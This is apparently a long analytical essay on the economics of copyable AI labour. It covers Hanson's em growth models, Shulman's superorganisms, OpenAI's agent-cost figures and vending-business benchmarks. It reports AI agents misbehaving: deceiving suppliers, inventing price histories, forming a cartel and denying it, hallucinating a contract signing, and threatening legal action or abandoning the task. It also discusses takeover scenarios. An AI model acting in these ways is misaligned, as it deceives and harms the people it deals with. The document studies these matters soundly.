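If at least one upload will work for only its running costs, copying continues until there are 100,000 lawyers. If even the least demanding upload wants $5,000 a year for itself, copying stops at a wage of $15,000 and about 44,000 lawyers. Human lawyers who need $30,000 to live on have to leave the trade once there are more than about 11,000 lawyers. With 100,000 lawyers, clients get a hundred times as much legal work for ten times the money, and the entire $1 billion they pay goes to the people who own the hardware or lent the money for it.

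Hanson expects wages to fall close to the cost of hardware because the people willing to work for the least could be copied many times. Few people today would accept bare subsistence, but investors would look for those who would, since they would be the most likely to repay a loan. If scanning a brain were expensive, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job.

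Total wealth would still rise. People who owned shares in the firms that lend to uploads could stop working and keep getting richer, while people with only their labour to sell would lose. Hanson advised governments to tax the uploads and compensate the losers, because a ban would only move the uploads to another country.

### Wages and growth in the formal model

Hanson put the argument into equations in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). He starts from a standard formula for the output of an economy,

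Y = A L^α K^β M^γ,

where L is labour, M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital and A is the general level of technology. The exponents give the importance of each input: 1% more labour raises output by about α per cent. Hanson's change is to let labour consist of humans plus machines that can replace them, L = H + U.

While such machines are too expensive to build, U is zero, and the human wage rises with output per person. Computers make people more productive in this phase, so both gain. Once it pays to build the machines, investors can spend their money either on an ordinary computer or on one that runs a mind, and they will shift it until both earn the same. In that case

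wage = (interest rate + yearly fall in computer prices) × price of a computer.

The right-hand side is the cost of owning a computer for a year, counting interest and lost value. If the computer that runs a mind costs $20,000, interest is 10% and computer prices halve every two years (a continuous fall of about 35% a year), the wage is about $9,000 a year. Two years later it is $4,500, and in the model it can fall below what a human needs to live.

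The growth rate of output is

g = (a + αh + γd) / (1 − β − γ),

where *a* is the growth of general technology, *h* the growth of the human population and *d* the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, with technology growing 1% a year and population 1.5%. This gives 4.3% growth, and the economy doubles every 16 years. When machines can do all human jobs, computers take over labour's part in the formula, so α becomes 0 and γ becomes 0.27. Growth jumps to

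(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.35) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45% a year,

and the economy doubles in 18 months.

Nearly all of that jump comes from the falling price of computers. If prices stopped falling, *d* would be zero and the formula would give 0.01 / 0.23, or 4.3%, the same rate as before the machines arrived. Copying alone would greatly enlarge the workforce once, but it wouldn't keep growth high. The model also assumes that factories and computers can be used as soon as someone pays for them and never wear out.

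In Hanson's second version of the model, the change is gradual because people's advantage over machines varies by job, and machines first take the jobs where it is smallest. Because each job makes the others more valuable, people in the remaining jobs earn more as machines improve, until machines do most of the work. The middle of the transition can be quick. If the human advantage is three times as large in the 75th-percentile job as in the 25th, and output per person grows by 22% a year, machines go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years.

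Human wages can escape the fall if the human advantage keeps growing without limit towards the hardest jobs, or if people will pay for service by a real human, perhaps for the status it gives. If such service jobs keep a share of 0.05 in the formula, human wages rise along with the economy, which doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

Hanson's article *Economics Of The Singularity*, in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, concludes that machines that merely match people at most important mental tasks are enough for very fast economic growth, however slowly their intelligence improves after that. The capped argument depends on this conclusion.

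### The world of *The Age of Em*

*The Age of Em* (2016) describes such an economy in detail, from wages to cooling pipes. Fitch notes in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Hanson, that Hanson puts the odds of the whole picture being accurate at less than one in a thousand. In the book, wages fall to at most about four times the cost of renting an em's hardware once 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs. Most of the wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each made up of all the copies of one person.

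Short-lived copies that Hanson calls spurs do most of the work. An em copies itself at the start of its working day, and each copy does one task, often about an hour long, and then ends or retires. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but the clan loses whatever a spur learned from its task. In Hanson's account, ems think of a spur's end as something they have chosen not to remember, rather than as a death.

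Hanson's best-known forecast is that the economy will double every month. His first argument is that some 3D printers can make half of their own parts in three days, so a printer could copy itself in one to five weeks, depending on how long the other half takes. His second argument is based on past growth. The farming economy doubled about every 900 years, about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy before it, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years, 60 times as fast as farming. If the next era speeds up by a similar factor, Hanson says, the economy will double every week to month. However, dividing 15 years by 60 to 250 gives a doubling time of between three weeks and three months.

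The typical em in the book runs at 1,000 times human speed, so it can exceed the limits of an individual human's ability. But Hanson says that this speed adds little to growth. Growth depends more on factories being able to make workers as fast as they make machines.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Hanson's spurs accept their own deletion because it suits their clan. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman had already considered in more detail what such workers could achieve. He points out that people's productivity varies a great deal with tiredness, distraction and boredom. An employer of ems could save a snapshot of a worker at its best, start a fresh copy from it for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards.

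Suppose a clerk processes 10 forms in the first hour of an eight-hour day and half a form less in each hour after that, for a total of 66. Restarting the clerk every hour from the morning snapshot yields 240 forms in 24 hours on the same hardware, more than three and a half times as many. Shulman also expects a severalfold gain for short tasks. For longer ones, the employer would let a copy learn what the job needs and then take a new snapshot.

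A self-interested em would try to escape deletion. Shulman therefore expects an advantage for "superorganisms", groups of related ems whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. A superorganism could try thousands of teaching methods on copies of one worker, keep the best-trained copy and delete the rest. Where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest gain in productivity would let the group outbid ordinary ems for computers.

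The same method would keep a group loyal. Copies that start with the same motives may diverge as they have different experiences, but a copy that works for only a short time has little chance to change. A government could test one em thoroughly and then staff its army and police with billions of short-lived copies. Shulman imagines a war in which the side that strikes first destroys its enemy but loses 90% of its own population. Ordinary people would be horrified by that loss, but a superorganism could treat it as routine and replace the lost copies on captured hardware. He concludes that a single power with bad values could take over more easily in a world of ems, though such groups could also enforce treaties that ordinary states can't.

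Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that evolution and human organisations both produce strong loyalty in small groups and much less in large ones, which suggests that shared values are hard to maintain at scale. He also argued that even minds with identical values can coordinate badly, and that ordinary contracts could secure most of the gains Shulman describes, because an em could agree before its creation to end when it could no longer earn enough to cover its costs.

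Hanson also sees a drawback in always restarting from one central copy. Copies that adapt to different jobs may have no easy way to merge what they have learned, and the copy with the best average performance may be worse at every job than a specialist. This is a problem for the capped argument, which relies on both premise 3 and premise 4. Restarting a worker every hour keeps it from getting tired, but it also forgets what it learned in that hour unless someone saves a new snapshot and decides whose experience goes into it.

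### Caplan's objections and Hanson's replies

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, criticized the book in a review for Econlib (2016). He called the monthly doubling its "single craziest claim". He argued that zoning rules, scarce natural resources and any crucial task that ems did badly would hold the economy back. He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate.

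Hanson replied that the same reasoning would have ruled out farming and industry, which both sped up growth enormously. He said obstacles would delay the em economy, but a city or nation that removed them could quickly dominate the world. Caplan answered, again in Econlib, that monthly doubling of the economy would require overcoming an accelerating series of obstacles. He thought one in a million was a generous estimate of the chance of such growth, even if ems did arrive.

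Caplan offers no model, but he is more convincing on this point. Two earlier jumps in growth are very little evidence for the size of a third, and a printer that copies itself still needs motors, chips and raw materials from industries that can't double in a month. The wage result is much more secure because it needs only cheap copying and competition between copies, so it would hold even in an economy that grew slowly.

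Caplan and Hanson also disagreed about what ems would be like. Caplan expected employers to copy the most docile people they could find and treat them as slaves, motivated by pain if necessary. His example was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked quickly under threat of execution. Hanson answered that slaves are rarely good at creative work, and in *My Questions For Bryan* he added that low wages and fast growth don't depend on how docile the copies are. The capped argument does depend on their docility, because in Caplan's view ems selected for docility would never threaten humanity, even in the long run.

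Caplan thought humans were in serious danger if Hanson was right about the ems' characters. Ems that live through millennia in one human year would pass through perhaps a hundred generations. If each generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing humans' property, the chance over the year would be about 40%. Hanson replied that he had only called a comfortable human retirement a reasonable hope, and that he could say little about what would happen after the em era, which lasts a year or two. Caplan's figure comes almost entirely from the ems' speed. At human speed, a hundred generations take about 2,500 years, so the calculation gives little support to an argument about minds that are no better than ours.

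In his 1994 essay, Hanson gave his own reason to hope that uploads would not attack humans. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, he argued, but they don't, because the two groups live together and depend on the same laws. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, and slaves do revolt, so he advised against segregating uploads or treating them as property.

### Growth models with copyable AI workers

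Recent models replace the em with AI and the price of a computer with the value of computing power, or compute. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) assumes that compute can do all economically valuable work. As compute becomes plentiful, wages settle at the value of the compute needed to reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of income falls to zero. Restrepo's result for wages is close to Hanson's, except that wages need not keep falling as they do in Hanson's model.

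This is because output in Restrepo's model ends up proportional to the total work done by people and compute. Suppose people supply 100 units of work and machines another 100, so people earn half of all income. If the machines' work grows to 9,900 units, people's share of income drops to 1%, but they earn as much per unit of work as before. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo as saying that average wages end up higher than before AI if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources.

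Epoch AI argues that wages could fall below subsistence because AI workers may multiply much faster than the physical capital they need. The world's supply of compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would take enormous effort. In a standard model where labour earns 60% of income, a hundred times as many workers using the same physical capital would produce 16 times as much and earn 84% less each. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* describes an exception. If people and capital are imperfect substitutes, more capital can raise wages even when machines could produce everything by themselves.

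Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work. He expects AI to take over all the bottleneck work but leave people some of the supplementary work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines what happens if some bottleneck tasks are physical. If compute is limited, people can keep those tasks because automating them is very expensive. If compute is unlimited, people keep them only if at least one essential task is impossible to automate at any price. The high cost of robots alone would therefore delay Hanson's result but not prevent it.

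It is hard to say how long the delay would last. In *Discussion* (2026), a comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian describe the paper's predictions as applying to a world with abundant computing power. Computing power might not be abundant in the first years of human-level AI. *GATE* (2025), a model that simulates AI automation and growth, includes tasks that depend on one another and resources in fixed supply. But it uses one fixed number for how well AI substitutes for people, and it leaves out regulations that restrict automation, the kind of obstacle Caplan had in mind.

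For the capped argument, these limits affect the number of copies as well as the growth rate. If machinery or land is short, each extra worker adds little, so adding copies stops being worthwhile sooner. The number of copies worth running could then be much smaller than the number the available chips could run.

### How far the theory fits today's AI

Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. Instead, language models already do paid work, while nobody can emulate a human brain. The part of his theory about copying applies best to these models. Companies already run them much as Shulman proposed to run ems, starting each instance afresh and ending it when its task is done, but without needing to find a worker who is willing to be deleted.

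The running cost is also a floor for the price of AI work, since no company can sell below it for ever. Whether the price falls that far depends on competition. Hanson noted in 1994 that a family of uploads might limit its own numbers to keep wages up, and a developer can limit the copies of its model in the same way. In the example of the lawyers, a company that owned every copy would stop at 25,000, charge $20,000 for each and make a profit of $250 million a year. At 100,000 copies it would make no profit. Competition from rival developers, or from models that anyone can download, would push the number of copies back up.

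Unlike a deployed language model, an em (an uploaded human mind) keeps learning. Hanson expected ems to borrow money and learn on the job, as people do, to enter trades in which none of them had any training. A language model's developer usually has to arrange the training first, which makes AI workers slower to spread into new jobs than ems.

Ems also have interests of their own. Hanson's lawyer decides whether a copy's life would be worth living, and the copy can own property and demand a wage above its running costs. An instance of a language model receives no wage, and the company decides whether to copy it. The price of AI work can therefore fall further than the price of an em's work, and the profit goes to the developer or the owner of the chips. Mistreated ems might rebel for the same reasons as human slaves, while a rebellion by today's models would have to come from goals that training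 gave them by accident. Hanson hopes that shared property laws would keep the peace, but such laws would do little to prevent conflict with workers that own nothing.

Finally, an em arrives with the whole range of human skills. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson compared machine ability to a rising sea and human jobs to the land it floods. Ems could take over most office jobs at once, because a mind that can do one can learn most of the others. Language models are strong at some tasks and weak at closely related ones, so Hanson's gradual model fits them better than his simple one. In the gradual model, the jobs that machines can't yet do become more valuable, so human wages can rise for a long time before they fall.

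## What AI labour costs in OpenAI's research organisation

In Hanson's models, competition pushes the price of copyable work down towards the cost of the hardware. The price of AI labour then depends on the cost of running an agent and how often the agent completes its task. The most detailed public figures on both come from OpenAI, whose researchers use the company's own coding agents throughout the day.

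OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI calculated these sums at its API prices, which outside customers pay for the same tokens, so its own spending on chips and electricity is presumably lower. It counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

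OpenAI's figure of 3.1 measures how long its agents run for each day a human works. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) points out that this comes to 24.8 hours of running time per eight-hour human day, including the time of helpers that agents start for themselves. A researcher who keeps three agents busy throughout the working day nearly reaches that total. The figure doesn't measure output, since six hours spent on a hopeless approach count as much as six hours spent fixing a serious fault. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) misread it, telling readers of Fortune that agents produce more than three days of research output for each day a human works.

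In most of this work, the agents carry out other people's plans. In January they mainly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were also answering technical questions and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning still made up very little of what they wrote. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once.

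### Spending has grown faster than running time

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, described OpenAI's chart of median spending, which starts near zero in February and climbs steeply from late July. OpenAI updated the figures in November in a second post, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that update's figures for the growth in running time, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the September spending figures.

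| 2026 | Median use per day | 90th percentile | Agent-workdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | about $50 | | |
| May | | | about 0.5 per researcher per calendar day |
| June | about $150 | | |
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 | 3.1 per human workday |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 | |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 | 5.7 per researcher per calendar day |

Agent running time grew elevenfold between May and October. Median spending in May was between April's $50 and June's $150, so it grew 16- to 48-fold by October. If the typical researcher's running time grew about as fast as the average, an hour of agent time at list prices became roughly 1.5 to 4 times as expensive.

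Either a higher price per token or more tokens per hour would have this effect. Willison guesses that the jump in late July came from staff getting access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. But token use had started growing earlier. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a paper by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues from OpenAI and several universities, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025.

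In early October, Emberson fitted a trend to the spending data for Epoch AI's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Median spending then rose by only 62% from September to October, while the 90th percentile still doubled. Extending either trend very far would be rash, because after a few more doublings each researcher would be using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing a day.

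The October figures also allow a rough estimate of what an agent costs per hour. At least half of the researchers used $2,400 or more a day, and a tenth used $23,000 or more. Average use was therefore at least

0.4 × $2,400 + 0.1 × $23,000 = $3,260 a day.

Average running time was 5.7 × 8 = 45.6 hours, so an hour of agent time cost at least $71 at list prices. If OpenAI averaged the spending over working days but the running time over all seven days of the week, the minimum is about $51. Both figures are well below the $3,000 an hour that Greenblatt supposed for the first expert-level AI. But they are no longer negligible next to a salary, and the agents are less able than an expert.

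### What OpenAI leaves unexplained

OpenAI says only that its findings are consistent with many employees' impression that agents are speeding up research. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since its records began in January 2025, and the rise coincided with heavier use of agents, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, because the work that agents can't do takes up a growing share of people's time and becomes the bottleneck.

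The same caution applies to success rates. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update, the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed over those months. The rates may have risen because the models improved or because researchers learned which tasks to give them.

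OpenAI also measured all of this itself. For the September figures, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the cases where the outcome was uncertain. OpenAI sells the agents it was evaluating, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* raised the same objection to the company's earlier paper on Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI has since repeated the 3.1 figure in an essay about its business. None of this makes the numbers wrong, and OpenAI did publish some unflattering ones, such as the share of tasks that needed intervention, which a company that only wanted to advertise would probably have left out.

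Limited outside evidence comes from a different company, Anthropic. METR examined Anthropic in the autumn and found that its models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI adds that this was not a controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Even if METR is right, the rate of progress nearly doubled, which is a much smaller effect than an elevenfold rise in agent hours might suggest.

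OpenAI asked 101 staff what they would give up to keep their AI agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. In a separate poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024, according to Infobae.

Taken literally, the first answer implies that a team of ten would give up four colleagues to keep agents for the other six. At the October median, those six would use $14,400 worth of agents a day, so this would save money at list prices only if each departing colleague cost more than $3,600 a day, or $450 an hour. Some of OpenAI's researchers may well cost that much, but few employees elsewhere do. The question was also hypothetical, and the people answering it don't pay for the agents.

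### Three prices that are easy to confuse

Claims that AI labour is getting cheaper can refer to the price of a token, the price of a completed task, or the price of replacing an hour of human work. The task price depends on how many tokens the agent uses and how often it fails. The price of replacing an hour of human work is the task price divided by the number of hours a competent person would have needed. These prices can move in opposite directions. If the price of a token halves but an agent uses four times as many tokens per task, the task costs twice as much.

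Token prices have fallen quickly. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens every day* cites an index showing that a million tokens cost over $2 in June 2026 and 99 cents on 5 September. Yet companies complained about their bills all year. Uber encouraged staff to use as many tokens as possible, used up its annual AI budget in four months, and then introduced spending caps. Accenture told employees to stop using AI for basic tasks. The research firm Gartner projects that by 2028 token costs could exceed the average developer's salary.

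The trend in the cost of completed work depends on whether the standard of performance is held fixed. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. That is faster than the fourfold fall in computing cost that Genewein and colleagues consider conservative, and slower than Greenblatt's estimate of twentyfold. But the paper also found that running the benchmarks with the best current models had become more expensive. That increase applies to OpenAI's researchers, who want the newest model for difficult work.

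The third price bears most directly on premise 2, that AI labour costs no more than human labour. Epoch AI estimated it alongside its 2025 count of digital workers, using the example of a bug that takes an engineer an hour to fix. The engineer might earn $50 to $100 for that hour. At $10 per million tokens, GPT-5's output on a task of that length costs $1 to $10, so the model is 5 to 100 times cheaper.

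That comparison assumes that the model succeeds and that nobody has to check its work. Both assumptions are reasonable for the tasks it uses, which come from METR's test suite, because software can mark them as passed or failed. They are much less reasonable for office work. Naam estimates from the companies' own data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already partly allows for unclear or impossible requests. He says that extrapolations from benchmark scores give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

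It is also hard to estimate how many hours of human work an agent has replaced. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long the contributions to OpenAI's public Codex software would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, on 8% of the days when a core contributor added something, the estimate for that day's work was more than 24 hours, up from 2% of days a year earlier. Epoch treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built it differently. If an agent writes a program that nobody would have paid an engineer to write, it has replaced no labour.

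### What failures and checking add

A simple formula combines these costs:

cost per success = (cost of a run + cost of checking it) / success rate.

Suppose an agent's run costs $10, an engineer paid $100 an hour spends 15 minutes checking the result, and half the results are good. Each success then costs ($10 + $25) / 0.5 = $70. If the engineer would have needed an hour to do the job, which costs $100, using the agent is cheaper. If only a quarter of the results are good, each success costs $140, and it is cheaper for the engineer to do the job without the agent. The costs are equal at a success rate of 35%.

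In both cases, most of the money goes on checking. Even if tokens were free, the agent with a 50% success rate would cost $50 per completed task, and the agent with a 25% success rate would cost $100, the same as the engineer. When people have to check an agent's work, cheaper hardware therefore can't make up for too many failures. Raising the success rate or checking faster would save far more.

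The formula assumes that the agent can try again and that each attempt has the same chance of success, but the agent fails some tasks every time. If the engineer takes over after one failed attempt, the expected cost is $35 plus the chance of failure times $100, which gives $85 at 50% success and $110 at 25%. The agent then saves less, but the break-even success rate is still 35%.

In OpenAI's November figures, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference systems. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports two more rates from the same update, 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for creating environments in which models train or take tests. The table applies the formula to an imaginary task that would take a human three hours and is worth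 $300. The run costs $30, the top of Epoch's range for GPT-5.

| Kind of work | Success without help | Most that a run and its check can cost | Time available for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | $237 | 2 hours 4 minutes |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | $216 | 1 hour 52 minutes |
| Launching training runs | 35% | $105 | 45 minutes |
| Creating training and test environments | 29% | $87 | 34 minutes |
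| Writing code for inference systems | 25% | $75 | 27 minutes |

If the run costs $60, every entry in the last column shrinks by 18 minutes, which leaves only nine for the inference code. The times are illustrative, because OpenAI's rates cover tasks of many lengths, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is large enough to remain even if the times are quite inaccurate. The answers to most technical questions can be checked in less than two hours, whereas 27 minutes is very little time to review code that took an agent the equivalent of half a day and is probably wrong.

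Longer tasks leave proportionately less time for checking, even though there is more work to inspect. At a 46% success rate, an engineer can spend up to 65 minutes checking a task that would take three hours to do, or a little over a third of that time. At a 35% success rate and the same running cost per human hour, the limit for a six-hour task is 90 minutes, or a quarter of the time.

Checks also miss some mistakes. TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can need substantial correction. In the example with 50% success, suppose the engineer misses one in ten of the bad results, and each one missed costs $500 to fix later. A hundred attempts then produce 50 good results and five undetected failures, which add $2,500 to the total. This raises the cost of each success to $120 and eliminates the saving.

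Tunguz, an investor who writes about software, compares the agents to a second and third shift whose mistakes the engineer has to sort out in the morning. He estimates that half of their work is scrapped. The comparison is good because factories do run night shifts that produce a lot of scrap, if materials are cheap and faults are easy to see.

### Which kinds of AI labour are cheap

On this evidence, premise 2 holds for well-defined tasks whose results are quick to check. The clearest case is writing a program that has to pass existing tests, because running the tests costs almost nothing and the agent can try twenty times. The premise also holds for answering technical questions, and for monitoring a training run if missing a fault isn't too costly. On these tasks the agent can be several times cheaper than a person even when it fails fairly often.

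The evidence doesn't support the broader claim that an AI employee is cheaper than a human one. A low hourly price is of little use when the agent can't do part of the job. Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, and its employees marked the results by hand. The summaries in Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* describe the models as reliable on well-defined tasks but unable to manage the more open-ended parts of a job. In the November round, none of the six models tested met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, which led its general capability index.

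The AI in the capped argument matches skilled people by assumption, so it would succeed as often as they do and need no more checking. The remaining cost would be the price of running it. At $50 to $70 an hour, it would already undercut many professionals, and OpenAI's cost of supplying it would be lower still. But today's agents cost that much while still below human level, and their hourly price has been rising with their ability. The first human-level AI workers could cost less than a senior researcher but more than an office clerk, in which case companies would run thousands of them before they ran millions.

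When a company owns or rents a fixed stock of chips, running an agent means giving up whatever else those chips could have done, so a developer will add agents only while they are worth more than the experiments they displace. In the November survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the agents. OpenAI's security measures in August showed how quickly computing power can be put to another use. In a single week, the chips allotted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and about 85% of that reduction went to other models.

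Karnofsky suggests that AIs could earn money and rent more hardware, but how much they could earn depends partly on the cost of checking their work. Suppose the agent whose runs cost $10 works for a client who pays only for good results, spends $25 checking each run, and could hire the engineer for $100 per good result instead. At a 50% success rate, the client spends $50 on checking for every good result, so would pay the agent up to $50 for it. The agent spends $20 on runs and can keep up to $30 for more hardware. At a 25% success rate, checking alone costs the client $100, so the agent earns nothing.

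## Agents left to run a vending business

A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. An AI agent can work all 168, or 4.2 times as many, as long as its chips have power. It needs no sleep or holidays, and dull work doesn't bore it. A person also spends some twenty years growing up and studying before starting skilled work, while every new instance starts with everything the model learned in training. A single instance could work the 90,000 hours of a 45-year career, at 2,000 hours a year, in just over ten years.

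A factor of 4.2 is small next to the millions of copies in Karnofsky's argument, and human organisations can also work around the clock. A hospital fills one post all week with four or five people in shifts. But some information is lost at each handover, and nobody on the rota follows the whole week's events. An agent that could stay with one plan for months would avoid these problems, and that matters more for the capped-capability argument than the extra hours do. The second half of premise 3, that each copy loses less along the way, is about the quality of the work, so long running times are not evidence for it.

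### A business made of easy tasks

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson founded Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests how well AI agents run businesses. Their 2025 paper, *Vending-Bench*, puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders stock by email and sets the prices. A helper agent stands in for the person who would fill the machine and collect the cash. Another model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the season and the day of the week.

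None of these tasks is hard, so the test mainly measures whether the agent can keep doing them. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, uses about 25 million tokens, and takes five to ten hours to simulate several months. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save unlimited notes.

Each model had five runs. One person also tried the task for five hours, through a chat window that offered the same tools.

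| | Average final net worth | Worst run | Average day on which sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | still selling at the end (day 67) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made far more than the person on average. In its best run it tracked daily sales of each product and noticed that weekends were busier, which the person had missed. But in its worst run it sold nothing, and each of the nine models had at least one run that ended with less than the original $500. Comparing worst runs is a little unfair to the models, because each model had five runs and the person had one. But the person thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely in any number of attempts.

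Most of the bad runs began when the agent assumed that an order had arrived by the morning of the delivery date in the wholesaler's email. It sent its helper to stock the machine, but the goods came later that day, so the helper reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead announced that the business had closed. When the $2 daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime, and it answered every later prompt by insisting that the business no longer existed.

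Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, checked its stock only once, before the goods came. It then wrote to the wholesaler every day, threatening legal action with 30 days' notice at first and eventually with one second's notice. A run with Gemini 2.0 Flash was one of the few that recovered. The model gave up early and wrote about its "existential dread", but hundreds of messages later it noticed that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to restock, and it began selling again.

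The agents were unreliable from the start, and a longer run gave them more chances to fail. These failures don't look like fatigue, because Claude's shortest run collapsed after about 18 simulated days while others went well for months.

### What the newer models earn

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* makes the business harder to run. Each run lasts a simulated year, in which the agent exchanges 3,000 to 6,000 messages and writes 60 to 100 million tokens. Some suppliers try to cheat, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds, but the agents have better tools for notes and reminders. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs, so it isn't comparable with the 2025 figures. GPT-6 Astra leads. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds the scores of three more models. The last column compares the scores with $63,000,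 Andon's estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn, as reported in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

| Model | Average balance after a year | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

The best runs no longer collapse as runs did in 2025. Andon Labs reports that the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of decline. Results also vary less. Andon gives Astra a margin of about $1,100 either way, whereas in 2025 Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst run earned about a fifth of the model's average.

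The remaining gap is in business skill. The best models find cheaper suppliers and bargain harder than the others, but they still earn only a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon thinks possible. That figure is a calculation, and no person has earned that much in the simulation. The record has risen by about $822 a month, and at that rate the gap would take nearly five years to close. However, Astra alone beat the best earlier score, Claude Opus 5's, by more than five months of gains at that rate. Newer models don't always do better, since Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5.

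*AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, points out that final balances reveal little about why one agent does better than another. Here, some of the reasons involve deception. Andon Labs found that all three of the models it added in September deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories while bargaining, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, sent competing agents to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later. Karnofsky's hidden headquarters would require such deception over long periods. The agents were told to make as much money as possible in a simulation, so their behaviour isn't evidence of a plan of their own, but it does suggest that the length of a run no longer rules such plans out.

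### Shops with real customers

A simulation leaves out most of what real customers can do to a shopkeeper. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius, an instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, while Andon's staff did the physical work.

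Claudius lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, but Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. An employee pointed out that a discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when nearly all the customers worked there. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

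On the afternoon of 31 March the agent invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon employee, and that night it claimed to have signed its contract in person at the cartoon Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering goods. When it realized the date was 1 April, it explained the episode as an April Fool's joke someone had played on it, and went back to work. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or why it ended.

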